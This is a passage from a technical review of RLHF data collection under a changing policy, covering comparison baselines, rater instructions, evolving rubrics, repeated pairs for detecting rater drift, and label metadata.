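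Using data only from the latest policy can also leave gaps in what the data covers. Meta trained the third version of its Llama 2 chat model only on the best-scoring responses from the second, and found that it had become worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added top responses from all earlier rounds, and says this fixed the problem but gives no figures. The gap was in the responses used to train the policy, not in human labels, but a reward model's training data can develop similar gaps. If the latest policy has stopped writing poems, new comparisons will contain none, so they would not help correct a policy that later starts writing bad ones.

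When Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of their pairs from the whole history, performance fell. Old labels can still be useful, though. QPA keeps every past label when it trains the reward model, which agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding about pooling. A sensible compromise is to ask most new questions about current outputs, keep old answers while they remain valid, and ask a small share of questions about old outputs to check that those answers still hold.

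Choosing pairs by uncertainty can still work when every option is still under consideration. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) wanted to find the best of several AI models for each prompt. They asked more often about the pairs of models whose ranking was most uncertain, and needed fewer comparisons than with uniform sampling. Any of their models might have turned out best, so every question was about options still under consideration.

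### What to compare with

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so Roy and colleagues fix one model's score at zero. If a developer instead fits scores separately in each round and sets each round's average to zero, the zero point moves every time the policy improves. A response that scores 1 in the first round may then be worse than one that scores 0 in the fifth. Comparing some responses in every round with the same reference keeps the zero point fixed, provided that raters still judge the reference in the same way.

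| The current policy's response is compared with | What a win means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed reference response | It is better than a standard that stays the same | The reference becomes too easy to beat |
| A response from an earlier policy | The policy has improved since then | Each round has a different baseline |
| Another response from the current policy | It is one of the policy's better attempts | The win rate can't show progress |

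Comparisons with a fixed reference become less precise as the policy improves beyond it. Each answer gives the most information about the gap between two responses when they are equally good. At a gap of 3, the better response wins 95% of the time, and the developer needs about five and a half times as many answers to estimate the gap as precisely as when the responses are equal. One solution is to keep several references of different quality and introduce a better one before the old one becomes useless. Raters would have to compare both references with the same responses for a few rounds so that the developer can connect the two scales.

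Before a release, raters can compare the new policy with an earlier one to check whether it is better. *CharacterFlywheel* reports such side-by-side tests between successive versions. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared a model's responses from before and after reinforcement learning, in random order and without knowing which was which. Hiding the source keeps raters from favouring a response because it comes from the newer version, although someone who has read thousands of responses may recognize a version by its style.

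Small wins over successive versions don't always add up to a large win over the original. If each version beats the one before it 60% of the time, Bradley-Terry scores imply that the tenth successor beats the original about 98% of the time. But if preferences are circular, the tenth successor might even lose to the original. The developer should therefore occasionally compare the newest version directly with a much older one.

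Comparing two samples from the current policy is convenient for training because the rater's choice shows which of the policy's present habits to reinforce. But the policy's responses beat one another half the time on average, however good the policy is. Meta varied its pairs by taking the responses from different versions of the model and changing how random the sampling was. Nie and colleagues drew alternatives from a pool of policies, and filtered the pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model would not rely on them. These methods also change the mix of opponents, which can affect a fitted score.

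Drawing most pairs from recent policies and a fixed share from permanent references seems best. The theory of Chen and colleagues supports this, since a fixed source of opponents made their training loop more stable. Nobody seems to have measured the right share with human raters.

### Telling raters how to judge

A developer can ask raters to judge in a particular way instead of guessing how they reach their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, tests this with the delivery-van game from the section on future behaviour. Some participants were steered towards judging by partial return (the money earned during a clip) and others by regret (how much the driving fell short of the best possible).

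In one experiment, the researchers showed participants the relevant quantity beside each path but didn't tell them to use it. In another, they taught participants to calculate the quantity, gave them practice with feedback, and asked directly which path scored higher. In the third, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" For partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and for regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

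The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended rule, first in a control group and then in the group that received the intervention.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
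| Rewording the question | 9 | Small but significant shift | No significant shift |

Showing the quantity had a large effect, but a real developer can't use this method, because calculating the quantity requires the reward function that the labels are supposed to reveal. Training is practical, but people who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return. The regret group may also have had less room to change, since the control group already followed regret 73% of the time. The small groups are another weakness, because the statistical tests used hundreds of answers from nine or ten people, and answers from one person tend to resemble each other.

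Rewording a question is easy, but the effect is hard to predict. In a version of the game that involved chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path ended. The question had no significant effect of that kind, but it moved answers significantly towards regret. A developer should test a new question on a few raters before using it for everyone.

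Getting raters to follow a rule doesn't help if their answers then lack the information the developer needs. People trained on partial return in the original game followed it well, but the reward functions learned from their answers produced good driving less often than those learned from the control group's answers. The researchers attribute this to the limits of partial return described earlier, which allow different reward functions to explain the same answers.

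Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their interventions change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is easy to defend in the game, because everyone had learned the same payoffs. But participants trained on partial return rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. The partial-return group's labels accurately show which path earned more, but would be misleading if used to infer which path they thought was better.

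Leaving raters without instructions also affects their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system. Ghafouri and colleagues add that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. A clearer question will reveal the misunderstanding, but repeating the same question won't, because each rater can be perfectly consistent.

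The objection is strongest when an instruction tells the rater how to answer as well as what question to answer. Asking her to assume that the current agent will finish the job makes her label easier to interpret. But if the developer tells her that small patches are better than rebuilds, the developer's preference enters the data, especially if the rater had no firm view before.

Giving raters information is usually easier to justify than giving them a rule. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human labels raised a reward model's score by 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and two responses. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and a description of what a good response needed, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other AI models. A rater who looks up a drug's side effects can judge accuracy better, whichever policy generated the answers. But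 if she asks another AI model which answer is better, she may only be recording that model's choice.

While the policy is changing, instructions to raters would probably be most useful if they named the baseline, for example "judge this as you would if every assistant wrote this well" or "judge whether this improves on the agent's usual work". No one appears to have tested whether such instructions can keep raters' standards steady for months.

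### Revising written criteria

Many developers now have a language model score responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Common training algorithms sample several responses to a prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average, so a criterion stops having any effect once every response in the group fully meets it.

*RARE* (2026) replaces such criteria during training. It looks for remaining differences in quality among the current responses, writes a new criterion for them, and keeps the other criteria. It then rescores the same responses before updating the policy. The number of criteria and the maximum score for each stay fixed, so the total score always ranges from 0 to 1.

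Scores can change meaning even when their range stays the same. Suppose a response gets 5, 4, 3 and 2 out of 5 on four criteria, for a total of 14/20, or 0.70. Every response now gets 5 on the first criterion, so the method replaces that criterion with a stricter one, on which this response gets 2. Its total falls to 11/20, or 0.55, although its text hasn't changed. Comparisons within the round are fair because the same rubric applies to every response, but a score of 0.70 from last month and one from today measure different things.

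Revised rubrics can also catch unexpected faults. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a language model that wrote research reports began to include irrelevant computer code, which the original rubrics missed. New criteria, generated by comparing the policy's current responses with one another, penalized the code, and fewer responses contained it as training went on.

Responses may get equal scores because the rubric misses their differences or because they really are alike. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) separates the two cases. Its method saves responses that differ but score similarly for improving the rubric, and leaves nearly identical responses out of the policy update.

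Revising rubrics takes extra computation. *EvoRubrics* (2026) reports about 80 calls to the judge model per training step, compared with 32 to 40 for simpler methods that sampled the same number of responses. The criteria may also follow the policy instead of guiding it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns of feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the scoring model. If the judge shares one of the policy's weaknesses, each new rubric may omit it again.

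This suggests some precautions, although they are inferences and not published results. The developer can score a fixed archive of old responses with each new rubric to see how much of a change in scores comes from the rubric. The developer should also check retired criteria occasionally, because a policy may lose a skill that is no longer rewarded, and should keep a few questions the same throughout. Meta revised many of its questions for the character-chat model, but always asked whether a response was an unjustified refusal and whether it repeated a stock pattern.

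### Asking the same pairs again

None of these measures shows directly whether raters have changed their minds. To check that, the developer has to set aside some pairs and ask raters about them again in every round, keeping the wording the same and randomizing the order of the two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items across sessions to find raters without stable opinions. Using repeats to track raters' standards while a policy changes extends their proposal and the baseline check by Stiennon and colleagues.

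Suppose the repeated pairs each contain a smooth summary and an accurate one. In the first round, 280 of 400 answers favour the smooth summary (70%). Three months later, 240 of 400 fresh answers do (60%). If nothing had changed, the best estimate for both rounds would be 65%, and the standard error of the difference would be

√[0.65 × 0.35 × (1/400 + 1/400)] ≈ 0.034.

The drop of 0.10 is about three standard errors (z ≈ 3). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this big, in either direction, about 3 times in 1,000. With only 100 answers in each round, the same drop would give z ≈ 1.5, which is weak evidence.

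The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If 20 people give 20 answers each, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, z falls to about 2.1. Raters who remember a pair may also repeat their old answer. It is safer to prepare a large set of similar pairs, randomly assign them to rounds, and show each rater a given pair only once. The developer should also analyze different kinds of pair separately, since opposite changes can cancel out in the pooled results. But a developer who tracks twenty kinds should expect about one to cross the usual 5% threshold by chance in every round.

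A reliable drop shows that answers have changed, but the new policy may not be the cause. During those three months, the developer may also have rewritten the instructions or hired new raters, and the existing raters may have gained experience. To isolate the new policy's effect, the developer has to vary raters' exposure to it. For example, a randomly chosen half of the raters could judge the new policy's outputs for two weeks while the other half judge the old policy's. Both groups would work on the same dates with the same instructions, then answer the same test pairs.

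If 60% of the first group's answers favour the smooth summary and 68% of the second group's do, exposure to the new policy accounts for about 8 points of the first group's fall from 70%. Both groups fell by the other 2 points, which must come from something else or from chance. A third group could judge the new outputs while believing they come from an unrelated system. If its answers match the first group's, ordinary contrast is the more likely cause, but if they match the second group's, raters are probably comparing the agent with its own past behaviour.

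The experiment costs money because half the raters spend two weeks on outputs from a policy that is about to be replaced. Some of that work is still useful, since it adds labels on older kinds of output. Importance weighting can't replace the experiment because the usual weights assume that the answers haven't changed.

### What to record with each label

Most of these checks require a dataset with more than a prompt, a winner and a loser. The extra information is easy to save when the rater answers, but often impossible to reconstruct later.

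| Record | What it allows the developer to do |
|---|---|
| Every option available, including ties and "reject all" | Look for effects of the menu and avoid counting copies as separate answers |
| The order of the options on the screen | Separate a preference for a response from a preference for its position |
| The policy version behind each option, its sampling settings, and the probability it gave the response | Reweight old labels, and account for who supplied the opponents |
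| The version of the instructions, question and screen | Tell a changed question from a changed standard |
| The date and a coded identity for the rater | Reconstruct what she had already read, and allow for several answers from one person |

When the rater judges unfinished work, the record should also state who the rater was told would continue it. The experiments by Cho and colleagues support saving the policy version, at least when the raters are simulated. No study seems to have compared training with and without a full record, so the case for the other entries rests on the effects described in earlier sections. Recording a coded identity creates a privacy risk, because it links each person to months of opinions, some about politics or morals. The developer should therefore get raters' consent and delete the link once the checks are done.
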